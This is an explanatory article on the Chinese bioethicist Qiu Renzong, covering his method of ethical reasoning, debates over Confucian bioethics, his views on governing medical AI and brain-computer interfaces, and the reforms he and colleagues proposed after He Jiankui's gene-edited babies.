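# Qiu Renzong on the ethics and governance of AI and other emerging technologies

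## Who is Qiu Renzong, and how does he think ethical questions should be answered?

Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗, born about 1933) is a Chinese philosopher and one of the founders of bioethics in China. Bioethics is the study of what people ought to do in medicine, health care and the life sciences, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient to die, or what a researcher must tell volunteers before testing a drug on them. Qiu made his career at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, the state's main research body for the humanities and social sciences. His later work, most of it co-authored, applies the same way of reasoning to data and artificial intelligence, and to the governance of research after He Jiankui announced in 2018 that children had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited.

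### Career and honours

Qiu began in the philosophy of science and turned to bioethics around 1980, when life support, assisted reproduction and organ transplantation were giving Chinese doctors new choices. Zhai Xiaomei (2004), in *ABA Country Report for China 2003*, traces the field's beginnings to a conference on the philosophy of medicine in Guangzhou in December 1979, where a major report dealt with the ethics of these techniques. Qiu's book *Bioethics* was published in 1987 and soon sold 50,000 copies. By then the public was arguing about these issues too. In a 1986 case, two sisters in Shaanxi province sued a doctor who had ended their dying mother's life at the request of another sister and a brother. The courts found that the doctor had broken the criminal law, but thought the offence too slight to punish.

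*Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist* (SciDev.Net, 2010) credits Qiu with bringing the Western debates on euthanasia and brain death into China. By then he was an emeritus fellow of the academy's Institute of Philosophy and chaired the academic committee of the bioethics centre at Peking Union Medical College in Beijing. He still listed both institutions as his affiliations in 2015.

That profile marked Qiu's 2009 Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science from UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific agency. He was the first winner from China. UN News reported in *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science* that he had written over 20 books and nearly 280 articles, and had drafted guidelines for researchers and policy-makers. In 2011 the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, gave its highest honour jointly to Qiu and Solomon Benatar, as the Center's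 *Henry Knowles Beecher Award* records. The award was then named after Beecher, who was famous for exposing unethical experiments. It has since been renamed, and *The Center's Highest Award* (2021) explains that new research showed Beecher had himself earlier tested drugs on adults without their consent.

### Principles, consent and review

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress won the Hastings Center's award the year before Qiu did. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) gave the field its common vocabulary. Daily Nous, in *Tom Beauchamp III (1939-2025)*, lists their four principles: respect for autonomy (a person's right to make their own decisions), avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. These "mid-level" principles are more specific than a general theory of morality but less specific than a rule about a particular treatment. Qiu offered Chinese readers much the same list in *生命伦理学*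 (Bioethics, 2004), an article for the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*: respect people, do not harm them, benefit them, and treat them justly.

Informed consent and ethics review put the principles into practice. Informed consent means that a person agrees freely after being told, and understanding, what is proposed and what the risks are. In ethics review, a committee examines a project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it.

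Both failed in a 2008 feeding experiment in Hunan province. A researcher from Tufts University in the United States gave primary school pupils Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain the precursor of vitamin A. According to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, neither the children nor their guardians had given informed consent, and the matter stayed hidden until Greenpeace exposed it in 2012.

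Qiu argues that the committee that approved the study should have asked whether anyone had tested the rice on adults before children ate it, whether Chinese children would benefit or were only supplying data for an American dispute, and how the researchers planned to get consent from parents who were already uneasy about modified food. By his account, the researchers got that consent by deceiving the parents.

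### Five marks of bioethics

These remarks on Golden Rice come from *理解生命伦理学* (Understanding Bioethics), an essay that Qiu expanded from a talk in Hong Kong in February 2015. The academy's Research Centre for Applied Ethics published it that year in the first issue of its newsletter, *应伦星空*. Qiu defends bioethics as a discipline with its own methods and lists five features that define it. It is normative, rational, practical, informed by evidence and experience, and secular. The essay is polemical, and Qiu uses each feature to exclude something that he thinks is mistaken for bioethics.

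Calling the field normative means that its questions are about what people ought to do and how they ought to do it. Surveys and case reports often reveal such questions but cannot answer them. Qiu therefore rejects the Asian Bioethics Association's definition of bioethics as the interdisciplinary study of philosophical, social, economic, therapeutic, religious, legal and other issues, saying that it turns a discipline into a bowl of chop suey.

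For Qiu, being rational means accepting a conclusion only on the strength of the argument for it, without deferring to authority or classic texts. Moral intuition may hint at which side to take, but it is not an argument. Feeling is an even weaker foundation. Qiu recalls that when a speaker at the congress defined bioethics as the love of life, delegates asked how anyone was to love flies, mosquitoes and scorpions. He also finds that many Chinese textbooks of medical ethics offer political slogans and admonitions where they should offer arguments.

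Bioethics exists to settle practical problems, and Qiu leaves the repair of ethical theories to other philosophers. More important for his method, he warns that nobody can settle a problem by deducing the answer from a principle. He cites Friedrich Engels, who held that principles are the result of an inquiry and not its starting point. One of his examples of this mistake is the conclusion that doctors must leave a dying patient untreated because the regulations require consent and nobody has given it. Another is the objection to trials in Africa that compared a short course of the HIV drug AZT with a placebo. The objectors reasoned from the Declaration of Helsinki, the world medical profession's code for research, which called for comparison with the best existing treatment. Qiu replies that the African patients had no treatment at all. This example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because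 critics could also ask, without deducing anything from a principle, why sponsors who could afford a trial could not afford the drug.

Qiu thinks ethical judgements need evidence, because a judgement made in ignorance of the facts is worthless. He borrows an example from the British philosopher W. D. Ross: someone who sees a doctor giving an injection cannot say whether she is acting rightly without knowing what is in the syringe and why. This requirement excludes armchair theorising. It also excludes the manuscripts that foreign journals send him to referee, in which people who know little about the situation in China tell its government what to do. He is just as firm that evidence is never enough. A trial may prove a drug safe and effective, but that does not mean a particular patient should take it. The patient may belong to the minority whom it does not help, or may not want it. Qiu therefore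 rejects the label "evidence-based bioethics".

The fifth mark, secularity, is the most contentious. Qiu argues that religion starts from faith and ethics from reason, and that "Christian bioethics" is therefore a contradiction in terms. He grants that theologians have done important work on the idea of "playing God", but he does not count it as bioethics. He applies the same judgment to "Confucian bioethics", which he says loses touch with reality and ends in moral preaching.

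This leaves Qiu with a procedure. An inquiry starts from a problem in the clinic, research, public health or an emerging technology, and the inquirer first separates the ethical question from the technical one. In his 2004 article, Qiu gives the example of a young woman with a harmful BRCA1 gene who, by his figures, has an 85 per cent chance of breast or ovarian cancer. Scientists can estimate that risk, but whether to tell her, and whether to advise her to have her breasts and ovaries removed now, are ethical questions.

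The inquirer then sets out the possible answers, with arguments for and against each. For Qiu, an argument has a claim, reasons, and an assumption that connects them. For example, someone might claim that airports should scan passengers' whole bodies because scanning makes airports safer. This assumes that airports should adopt any scan that makes them safer, and critics can challenge that assumption more easily once it is stated.

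Qiu applies principles through reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between rules, intuitions and the facts of the case. Sometimes the rule holds, but sometimes following it would have such bad consequences that the case becomes an exception or the rule has to change. For the same reason, Qiu is flexible about theory, and he compares relying on a single ethical theory to expecting one cat to catch all the mice in the world.

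The last step is to propose a change to a law, policy or institution. He writes that it is the legislators' problem if they ignore the proposal, but the bioethicists' problem if they publish papers and never propose anything. Much of his later work on governance follows from this view.

### Bioethics without ethics

Qiu criticises what he calls "de-ethicising" (去伦理学), in which people keep the forms of bioethics but drop the reasoning. He says journals print sociological surveys in place of ethical analysis, and textbook authors copy conclusions from one another without checking them. He cites textbooks that repeated another book's description of disabled people as "inferior births" and its list of kinds of people who should not have children.

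Qiu mainly criticises ethics committees. Some have written several hundred standard operating procedures and tick them off one by one, while hardly weighing a study's risks to its subjects against its benefit to society. That weighing is a moral judgement, in which members with different values and training have to persuade one another. Qiu remarks that if a mechanical procedure could make this judgement, no committee would be needed, because a computer could calculate the verdict from the procedures and the research protocol. He is nearly as sceptical of accreditation, which works for factories because a production line runs the same way every day. He cites the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who told an audience in Beijing that there was very little evidence that accreditation improved ethics review.

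Zhai had made a similar complaint in 2004, reporting that China had set up at least 165 review committees for drug trials since 1999 and that nobody inspected their work. Many members had little training in ethics, and some committees examined only the science.

### The dispute over a Chinese bioethics

In the essay, Qiu also criticizes a strategy he calls 打文化牌, literally "playing the culture card". (The English abstract of the journal version, Qiu (2015), in *理解生命伦理学*, has "building culture brand".) He says its advocates think that Western scholars have already covered bioethics thoroughly, so Chinese scholars can contribute only by drawing on Chinese culture. He doesn't object to using traditional ideas where they help, but he disputes that this is the only way they can contribute, and he thinks most people who attempt it do it badly.

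Some writers have quoted Confucius's saying that the gentleman is not a vessel (器) to oppose the sale of organs, because the same character occurs in the Chinese word for a bodily organ. They misread the saying, which is about devotion to the Way. Qiu adds that even if Confucius had condemned the organ trade outright, that would not be an argument against it.

Others skip the problem itself. Qiu describes a thesis whose author found unfairness in China's health insurance, stated that Confucianism opposes unfairness, and concluded that the system should follow Confucius. Qiu told the examiners that Confucianism had defended inequality more openly than any other school, so by the author's logic China should follow liberalism. Nobody could have learned from either conclusion what caused the unfairness or how to remove it.

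The programme he was attacking is based in Hong Kong, where Hong Kong Baptist University has held symposia on Chinese bioethics since 2007. The programme's case is better than those examples suggest. Fan Ruiping, a philosopher at the City University of Hong Kong, argues in *導論：生命倫理與文化自覺* (Bioethics and Cultural Self-Awareness, 2014) that readers of a molecular biology paper cannot tell, and do not need to know, whether its author is a Christian. In bioethics, he argues, the questions, the analysis and the solutions all carry values, and a scholar who tries to set his own values aside will only produce vague work.

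The American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt makes the other half of the argument in an abstract in the Centre for Applied Ethics' *Ethics and Society Newsletter* (2013). He argues that philosophers since Kant have failed to prove by reason alone that the content of Western secular morality binds everyone. Secular bioethics is therefore, in his view, one moral tradition among several and has no authority to judge the others, so Chinese scholars are free to build on Confucian commitments without first justifying them in Western terms.

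If Engelhardt is right, Qiu's fifth mark is hard to defend, because "secular reason" would be one more position in the dispute. Fan's point is a weaker objection, because Qiu himself says that norms carry values and demands that people defend their values with reasons others can examine. But Qiu does not prove the principles he starts from. In 2004 he wrote that ethical norms are found in codes, conventions and customs that exist before any individual learns them, and on that view Chinese custom would seem to deserve some consideration.

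Engelhardt's argument also applies to Confucian morality. If reason cannot establish any morality with content, it cannot establish a Confucian one, which then binds only those who already accept it. This raises the question of how many people in China do. Zhang Shunqing, who supports the programme, raised this difficulty in a paper for the 2016 symposium of the Baptist University centre. Zhang argued that Chinese culture also includes Daoism, Buddhism and Legalism, that Marxism is the official mainstream, and that anyone who singles out Confucianism must justify the choice.

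Choosing a tradition does not settle cases either. In the symposium abstracts in the Centre's newsletter, Xu Hanhui draws on Confucian benevolence to argue that the government should lift its ban on surrogate motherhood, while Liu Xiaofeng appeals to the Mandate of Heaven against synthetic life and human cloning. Starting from Confucianism did not determine either conclusion, so a reader who wants to choose between such positions still needs the kind of argument Qiu asks for.

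The practical difference is clearest in their views on consent. Several of the Confucian writers want the family to share in medical decisions as a matter of principle, and Guo Zhengrong, who writes from a hospital, calls absolute individual self-determination "ethically improper". Qiu's colleague Zhai also observes that Chinese patients are closer to their families than Western patients are, and that China's 1998 rules on genetic samples required consent from both the donor and a family member. She treats this as a fact researchers must take into account, but leaves open how the family's permission should relate to the individual's consent.

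Qiu treats culture similarly when he writes about embryo research. *Attitudes Towards the Donation of Human Embryos for Stem Cell Research* reports that he thinks donation meets fewer moral obstacles in China than in Christian societies, partly because of Confucian influence, and that he still wants regulations to protect donors. He uses Confucianism to explain what people in China are likely to accept, while Fan and his colleagues want to use it for the justification as well. Fan, Zhang and Chen (2024) continue this work in *前言:当代生命技术的中国伦理探索*, which introduces a new volume on constructing a Chinese bioethics for the age of biotechnology.

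## How does he apply bioethics to data, AI and human enhancement?

Qiu classes AI, like gene editing, as an emerging technology, one that is still taking shape and whose benefits and harms are uncertain. He set out his position at a round table on research ethics in China, which Jia (2020) published as *Research ethics* in the journal *National Science Review*. The other participants included his colleague Zhai Xiaomei, the philosopher of technology Duan Weiwen and the AI scientist Zeng Yi.

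### Rules before the technology

Qiu wants each emerging technology to have its own regulations, based on ethical inquiry carried out beforehand. He calls this "ethical thinking ahead". Chinese policy has a similar slogan, "ethics first" (伦理先行), which means examining the ethical questions before and during research rather than after harm has occurred. Qiu cites genetics as evidence, where the rules still lagged behind the science even after decades of debate had produced several regulations.

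The demand for separate rules fits Qiu's objection to deducing answers from principles. A regulator cannot deduce from "avoid harm" what a hospital must do with a diagnostic program. Duan agreed. For example, he said, before an AI algorithm is widely used, someone has to establish whether it is transparent and whether people can interpret its results.

Qiu's demand for early rules is harder to reconcile with the rest of his thinking, because he wants judgements to rest on evidence, and much of the evidence about a technology's effects appears only once people use it. His answer is for Chinese experts to draft a tentative standard from existing foreign and international guidelines, invite outsiders to a conference to discuss it, and "slowly" arrive at binding rules that suit Chinese conditions. But the geneticist Huang Junjiu warned in the same discussion that genetics, AI and brain science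 may all develop far faster than ethics. If so, a slow procedure could produce good rules for systems that are no longer in use. Regulators could reduce that risk by putting the tentative standard into force early and revising it, though Qiu did not propose this.

He blamed officials for part of the delay. When scientists invited him to help draft the 863 Program, a state plan for high technology, some policymakers told him it was time to advance science, not to discuss ethics. Others thought looser rules than those abroad would help China move faster.

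He was equally critical of his own profession. He said that very few Chinese researchers appeared at international conferences on AI ethics because Chinese ethicists had not studied AI in practice. "You have no right to speak without investigation," he told the other participants, quoting Mao Zedong. The English-language literature on the ethics of medical AI was growing quickly at the time. Wang, Sun and Xu (2023), in *Development Trends of Ethical Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, counted 34 papers in 2018, more than 100 in 2019, and about twice as many again in 2020. They did not sort the papers by the authors' nationality, so their count cannot confirm Qiu's complaint.

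### What carries over from medical research

Qiu drew two principles from the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. The first is that research must benefit society, while minimizing risks and maximizing benefits. The second is that researchers must get each participant's informed consent. He added that it would be "ridiculous" to reject this consensus by appealing to China's cultural characteristics.

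The Code deals with experiments on people, and Qiu did not explain how far it applies to AI. Zeng said that ethical guidelines in the life sciences tell researchers how to conduct experiments, whereas AI ethics has to cover research, development and use, so regulators must govern the products as well as the researchers. The difference matters because a volunteer in a drug trial knows about the trial and can refuse to join, while someone whose scan goes through a hospital's software may never know it was used.

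Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medicine. They write that many of the principles proposed for medical AI come from traditional medical ethics and now need re-examination, because software is taking over part of the doctor's role and changing how doctors and patients deal with each other. Some philosophers have asked whether the usual four principles need a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how a system reached its result. Qiu's approach allows such additions, since he expects each technology to need its own rules.

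### An illustration: a diagnostic model trained on old records

The following invented case applies principles that Qiu has stated, but the conclusions are not his. A city hospital has 200,000 chest scans from the past fifteen years and the diagnoses that followed. It wants to use them to train a program that detects early lung cancer. A company will build the program in return for the right to sell it.

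The patients agreed to the scans for their own treatment, and nobody asked them about using the scans to train software. On Qiu's account of consent, the hospital should now find them, explain the project and let them choose. But some have died, others have moved away, and those who reply will probably differ from those who do not, perhaps by being younger or living nearby. Strict consent could therefore make the program less fair, because a program trained only on scans from patients who reply may work badly for everyone else.

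Qiu allows exceptions, as in his example of the dying patient. But that exception helps the person whose consent is missing, while training the program helps future patients and the company, so the hospital needs a different justification. It might argue that the risk to former patients is very small, provided that it removes their names, announces the project publicly and lets anyone withdraw.

Qiu, who published a paper on the ethics of big data with Huang Wen and Zhai in 2014, has paid particular attention to digital identity, the data by which a system recognises and describes a person. Removing names from such data protects people less than it seems to, because a date of admission, an age and a home district may be enough to identify a patient. In *Exploring the social, ethical, legal, and responsibility dimensions of artificial intelligence*, Rosemann and Zhang point out that the data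 medical AI relies on can also cover mental health, family circumstances and sexual orientation. They warn that thieves may steal this data, companies may sell it, and others may use it to discriminate against people for their present or future illnesses.

Even if a patient's consent were perfect, her data could affect people who have not consented. 大数据时代下新的“个人决定”与“知情同意” (New "Personal Decisions" and "Informed Consent" in the Age of Big Data) argues that big data turns consent from an act that concerns oneself into one that concerns others, which makes it a new kind of moral responsibility. A patient who releases her scan and family history also reveals something about her sister, and helps the company that receives them draw conclusions about strangers with similar records. Qiu's account of consent, in which each participant decides for herself, does not cover these people.

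Qiu's questions about risk and benefit in the Golden Rice study also apply well to the hospital's program. He asked about earlier tests on adults, and the hospital's committee can similarly ask whether the program will first run in the background, with staff checking its answers against later diagnoses before any doctor relies on them. He also asked who would benefit, so the committee should find out whether the hospital will get the finished program or whether its patients are supplying data for a product that only richer hospitals can buy. The committee should also ask who profits, because a hospital that shares in the sales would have a financial interest in the product it is judging. Qiu told the round table that policies which only encourage scientists to make money trap them in conflicts of interest.

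An overall error rate can hide unfair differences between groups. Suppose that 90 per cent of the cancer patients in the test are long-term city residents and 10 per cent are migrants from the countryside, whose scans often come from older machines. The program misses 4 per cent of cancers in the first group and 14 per cent in the second. Its overall miss rate is 5 per cent (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14), which may be excellent compared with the radiologists' record, but a migrant with cancer is three and a half times as likely as a resident to get a false all-clear. Qiu's principle of justice gives the committee a reason to ask for the separate figures, but no standard for how large a gap is acceptable.

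Most of the migrants whom the program will fail are future patients, not participants in the study. Qiu asks committees to weigh risks to subjects against benefit to society. The subjects here are the people in the old records, who risk losing privacy. The future patients count only as part of "society", where the many people the program helps easily outnumber them. A committee could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and never discuss the most serious harm, which is the harm to the migrants whom the program fails.

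Ji (2024), who helps run a clinical research institute in Shenzhen, argues that review models based on traditional bioethics need adjusting because medical research has become more complex and now affects whole societies and political systems. Ji also wants research teams and institutions to consider virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Ji wants researchers, philosophers, sociologists and policymakers to take part in governance.

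Qiu could accept most of this. He is flexible about rules and theories, and he says review boards already include scientists, ethicists, lawyers and a layperson. Neither list specifically includes the patients whom a program is most likely to fail. The medical historian Zhang Daqing raises this problem in *AI与伦理* (AI and Ethics), a newspaper feature on medical AI by Zhang Fan (张帆, 2026). He says older people and others with little access to digital technology gain least from it, are worst placed to recognise its risks, and have no part in making the rules or holding anyone to account.

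Another weakness is that conditions may change after approval. The company may update the program, or a hospital with different patients may buy it. In the same feature, the ethicist Liu Junrong says that "ethics first" cannot depend on review alone, because researchers have to carry out what the committee approved. He adds that committees vary in ability and should bring in outside experts when their members do not know a technology. Qiu's complaint about box-ticking committees supports Liu's point about competence. But even a competent committee will miss a fault that appears two years later if it reviews the system only at the start. Zeng's demand for rules that cover the whole life of a system addresses this problem more directly than anything Qiu said at the round table.

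### Who is responsible?

When the program misses a tumour, the patient may blame the doctor who trusted it, the hospital that bought it or the company that built it. The four principles describe what people owe a patient, but not how to divide blame among several parties. Zhang Daqing lists clear responsibility for errors among the conditions for doctors' trust in AI. Zhang also says that Chinese medical staff know a good deal about these tools and expect much of them, but use them little.

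Many of these systems are also "black boxes", which nobody can easily explain to their users. Rosemann and Zhang argue that this can weaken the autonomy of both doctors and patients. It also affects consent as Qiu describes it, because doctors cannot help patients understand a recommendation that they do not understand themselves. Doctors can still tell patients how often the system is wrong, and for which kinds of patient. That may be enough for a sensible choice, as it is with drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands.

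At the round table, Qiu did not discuss whether a machine could itself bear responsibility or have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake. Two of his other arguments are related to this question. One is his remark about a computer replacing the ethics committee, an idea he plainly thought absurd. But he was attacking checklists, and the computer he imagined only follows fixed steps, so the remark does not settle what to think of a system that can give reasons and respond to objections.

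In the other argument, from 2002, Qiu held that China should recognise animal rights. He also introduced Chinese readers to the idea of speciesism, which is prejudice in favour of one's own species. Someone who rejects speciesism cannot deny a machine moral consideration merely because it is not human. They would have to ask whether it has interests, for example whether it can suffer, and the case for animal rights does not settle that.

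Zhang Shunqing (2023), the philosopher who questioned why Chinese bioethics should rest on Confucianism alone, thinks traditional bioethical principles can deal with the problems AI causes as long as it remains under human control, especially if it is only a tool. He thinks they no longer apply if AI can reason as people do or better, and so overturns humanity's position as the subject in the world. He therefore wants bioethicists to concentrate on how people should regulate AI's development.

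This conflates superior reasoning with escape from human control. A program may reason better than any radiologist while the hospital can still switch it off. Patients could still suffer harm, deception or unfair treatment, so the duties to them would remain. But the hospital could no longer assume that a doctor can check the program's work, and both the review and the division of responsibility in the hospital case depend on that assumption. Zhang's limit is therefore more convincing as a warning about oversight than as a claim that the principles would stop applying.

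### Brain-computer interfaces and enhancement

Zhang was writing about brain-computer interfaces, devices that record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer. These devices also raise the question of human enhancement, the use of technology to increase human capacities beyond what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) observes that nobody objects when people improve themselves with exercise, glasses or music lessons. The disputes are about issues such as the limits of legitimate health care and the fairness of competition in sport and war.

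At the round table Qiu asked for rules based on ethical inquiry for all emerging technologies, "no matter what they are", including these devices. Under his principle on risk and benefit, the purpose of an implant also matters. Suppose surgeons offer the same device to a paralysed woman, who could use it to write messages, and to a healthy office worker, who hopes to work faster. The operation may be about equally dangerous for both, but the woman could regain the ability to communicate, while the office worker would gain some speed if the device works as he hopes. A committee could approve the first operation and refuse the second without deciding whether enhancement is wrong in itself.

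It could not do so simply by separating the sick from the healthy. The woman with the BRCA1 gene in Qiu's 2004 article is not yet ill, but preventive surgery would still protect her health. An implant that slowed memory loss in old age would be harder to classify, since people disagree about how much memory health requires. Weighing the risks and benefits of each use avoids some of that dispute, although a committee still has to decide how much to value a gain in ability.

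Zhang Xinqing and Wang Xiaonong (2023), of Peking Union Medical College, add two reasons for caution. Tests of these devices involve uncertain risks, and the technology is "dual use", meaning that people can use it for harm as well as good. Consent protects people less when an employer or commanding officer offers the device, because those who refuse may lose a job or a promotion. Qiu told the round table that military hospitals and institutions need better supervision, and although he did not mention implants, the remark is quite relevant to them.

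Tang (2023), who teaches medical humanities in Tianjin, is more welcoming of implanted interfaces. He argues that doctors need not restrict them to the narrowest range of uses, and that giving them to healthy people for enhancement will offer future society more options. He also cites a new professional consensus in China as evidence that experts from several fields can agree on binding guidelines in advance, which is close to what Qiu asks for. But the first healthy volunteers for enhancement would undergo brain surgery so that other people might have more options later. Ethics committees let healthy people join early drug trials for the benefit of others when the risk is low, so Tang's case for enhancement depends on showing that the surgery can become comparably safe.

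## What did he and his colleagues propose after the gene-edited babies case?

Chinese regulations already prohibited implanting gene-edited embryos when He Jiankui did so in 2018. Qiu and his colleagues spent much of the following year asking why nobody had stopped him and how to prevent others from doing the same.

### The case

On 26 November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third gene-edited child was born later. Cohen explains in *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation* that He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA, to disable a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The twins' father carried the virus, and He Jiankui said he wanted to "genetically vaccinate" the girls against it.

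In *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*, an essay for the Hastings Center, Qiu, Zhai Xiaomei, Lei Ruipeng and Zhu Wei gave three reasons why the parents' consent was invalid. He Jiankui did not tell the couples everything, he had them sign a confidentiality agreement, and he promised each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000), enough to distort their judgement. In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in summer 2019, Zhai, Lei and Qiu added that even if the twins never catch HIV, nobody will be able to tell whether the editing protected them or made them more vulnerable to something else. Without a reliable estimate of risks and benefits, no researcher could have told the parents what they needed to know, so on this argument even an honest one could not have obtained valid consent.

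He Jiankui also had an ethics approval in the name of a Shenzhen hospital. *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (Zhang Zhihao, 2019) reports that provincial investigators found that it was forged. Qiu had rejected the approval before that, in his slides for a Hong Kong summit that opened the day after He Jiankui's announcement, *Ethical and Governance Challenges Raised by Human Genome Editing* (2018). Qiu argued that the hospital's committee belonged neither to He Jiankui's university nor to the institution where he did the editing, so its approval would have been worthless even if genuine.

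In the same slides, Qiu classed the experiment as enhancement and compared it to shooting a bird with a cannon, since there are simpler ways to prevent HIV infection. The Hastings Center essay later explained that the experiment was enhancement because the embryos were normal and had no defective gene to correct. A reader of the essay objected that He Jiankui was trying to prevent a disease, and that the real issue was whether editing was the best way to do it, given that clinics can wash HIV out of sperm. Qiu had made the same point with his cannon comparison. It is a better argument than the one about enhancement because it holds however the experiment is classified.

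He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The health commission banned him from assisted reproduction for life. In *Chinese Bioethicists: He Jiankui's Crime is More than Illegal Medical Practice*, Lei and Qiu (2020) called it "ridiculous" to reduce the affair to that offence. The court used an article of the criminal law that applies to people who practise medicine without a licence. He Jiankui's other breaches, of administrative rules and ethical norms, were not crimes. A licensed doctor who had done the same thing might therefore have escaped the charge. China has since closed this gap. In *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Zou, Li and Tao (2025) report that both the Civil Code and the Criminal Law now prohibit implanting edited embryos.

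The case did not turn Qiu against gene editing. When some Chinese scientific societies rejected all editing of embryos, eggs and sperm, he and his three co-authors replied that the societies were throwing the baby out with the bathwater. The four wanted a moratorium on using gene editing in reproduction, but they kept the prevention of grave genetic disease as a goal. In his slides, Qiu mentions some 47 million people in China who carry a gene for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Zou and colleagues record that the ethicists later set out 11 conditions that heritable editing would have to meet before doctors could use it.

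### The diagnosis

The same four people published *Reboot ethics governance in China* in *Nature* on 9 May 2019. Lei, of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, was the first author and Qiu the corresponding author. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told Cohen that it was "courageous" of them to write so bluntly.

They treated He Jiankui as the product of a system. *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*, published in Scientific American, describes that system's culture as *jigong jinli* (急功近利), the pursuit of quick successes and short-term gains. Researchers who could say they were the first in Asia or the world to discover something got more than their share of jobs, funding and favourable reviews. New methods sometimes reached patients without solid basic research behind them. The four had already blamed money in their Hastings Center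 essay. He Jiankui had been running eight biotech companies, and they criticised a policy that encourages university scientists to run businesses and share the profits with their universities.

Qiu and his colleagues also blamed the government's structure, in which several ministries shared oversight of research. They called this system "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance" and wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to take charge.

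This account fits the case well but explains less than it seems to, because scientists elsewhere also compete to be first. The four authors cited Woo Suk Hwang, the South Korean stem cell researcher who fabricated data, as evidence that such scandals can happen without China's political system. The new element in He Jiankui's case is how easily he got past everyone who should have checked him.

### Six recommendations

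Wang Quan's article for Lei's university, *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology* (2019), sets out the commentary's six proposals. The first, on regulation, was that government departments, with help from scientists and bioethicists, write ethical standards and interim rules before anyone developed or used a new biological technique. The authors also asked for severe penalties, because the old rules had hardly any. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* describes those rules as departmental documents under which the authorities could hardly have held He Jiankui to account.

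Qiu and his colleagues also proposed a public national registry of each trial's protocol, its ethics approval, and the people and institutions behind it. The registry is meant to reduce secrecy. He Jiankui claimed to have done a great many animal experiments but published none of them, so other scientists could not see where his work was heading. But someone also has to read the registry. Joy Zhang and Lei point out in *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* (2023) that He Jiankui did submit a record of his project to a Chinese database, and no authority reviewed it.

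Third, the National Health Commission would monitor every gene-editing centre and fertility clinic in the country, public or private, and check the progress of trials, their ethics approvals and the participants' consent. Staff would have to train in research and clinical ethics. Of the proposals, this one would probably have been the most likely to catch He, because an edited embryo must be implanted to become a child, and an inspector at the clinic could have telephoned the committee whose approval he had forged. Qiu's slides give an earlier example of what happens without such checks. Between 2005 and 2012, hundreds of Chinese hospitals, working with biotech companies, sold unproven stem cell treatments to at least tens of thousands of patients. Only one professional society, for diabetes specialists, told its members to run clinical trials first.

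The fourth proposal was for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences to send research institutions the current rules, suitable consent procedures and news of technical developments, and to offer the same material to people thinking of joining a trial. The authors hoped this would help researchers recognise violations sooner. A couple who had read a proper consent procedure might well have been suspicious of He Jiankui's confidentiality agreement. But by the authors' own account, several American scientists knew of his plan, and one objected to it. They understood that something was wrong, so better information would not have made them report it.

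The fifth proposal is for the government to support bioethics training for students, researchers and science journalists. Zhang Zhihao describes a 2018 survey of 12,332 Chinese scientists that showed the need for this training. Nearly 90 per cent thought unethical practices deeply harmful, but fewer than a quarter said they always considered ethics when designing an experiment, and only 5 per cent knew much about ethical guidelines beyond those on academic honesty.

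The last proposal, to prevent discrimination against disabled people, has the least to do with how He Jiankui escaped notice. It responds to textbooks that Qiu had attacked for describing disabled people as "inferior births". According to his slides, about a dozen such books appeared between 2010 and 2015, and their authors wanted compulsory sterilisation, which would have affected tens of millions of people. Qiu worries about how doctors trained on these books would use gene editing. If some families edited out a genetic disease and others did not, people might come to see the unedited families and their children as inferior. The commentary therefore makes protection from discrimination a condition for allowing the technology.

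Qiu and his colleagues proposed lifelong health monitoring for the children already born, and they wanted a committee of international experts to examine He's data. In 2022, Lei and Qiu called on the government to protect all three children, according to the South China Morning Post's *'We should be prepared'*.

### From gene editing to other technologies

Scientific American lists the technologies in the *Nature* commentary as gene editing, stem cells, mitochondrial transfer, neurotechnologies, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs or tissues into people). AI is not on that list. The article in *Issues in Science and Technology* mentions AI, but only as "the application of artificial intelligence (AI) to medicine", alongside much the same biological techniques.

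Zhai, Lei and Qiu group these technologies together because they share three features: they could bring great benefits but also extraordinary risks, some of which would fall on future generations; their effects are uncertain; and they raise ethical problems nobody has faced before. Their example of the third feature is medical AI, where patterns in past data can carry racist or sexist assumptions into predictions. Yet their list of technologies for which Chinese bioethicists plan to draft regulations includes genome editing, stem cells, xenotransplantation, synthetic biology and nanomedicine, but not AI.

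They criticise the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which favours wide freedom to experiment with new technologies. They accept it for familiar technologies, but for new ones they want ethical inquiry and tentative rules first, with revisions as experience grows. Qiu also defended this "ethical thinking ahead" at Jia's round table. "Ethics first" later became government policy, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*.

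The article is more specific about institutions than the commentary. A project using one of these technologies would need approval from its institution's committee, a provincial or municipal committee, and a national committee. Scientists would publish early and negative results as well as final ones. The authors welcome the health commission's draft regulations, whose penalties range from a public warning to the suspension of a licence. They also say that scientists cannot regulate themselves, because their expertise lies elsewhere and fame and money tempt them as much as anyone else. They want officials, scholars in the humanities and "public stakeholders" to take part.

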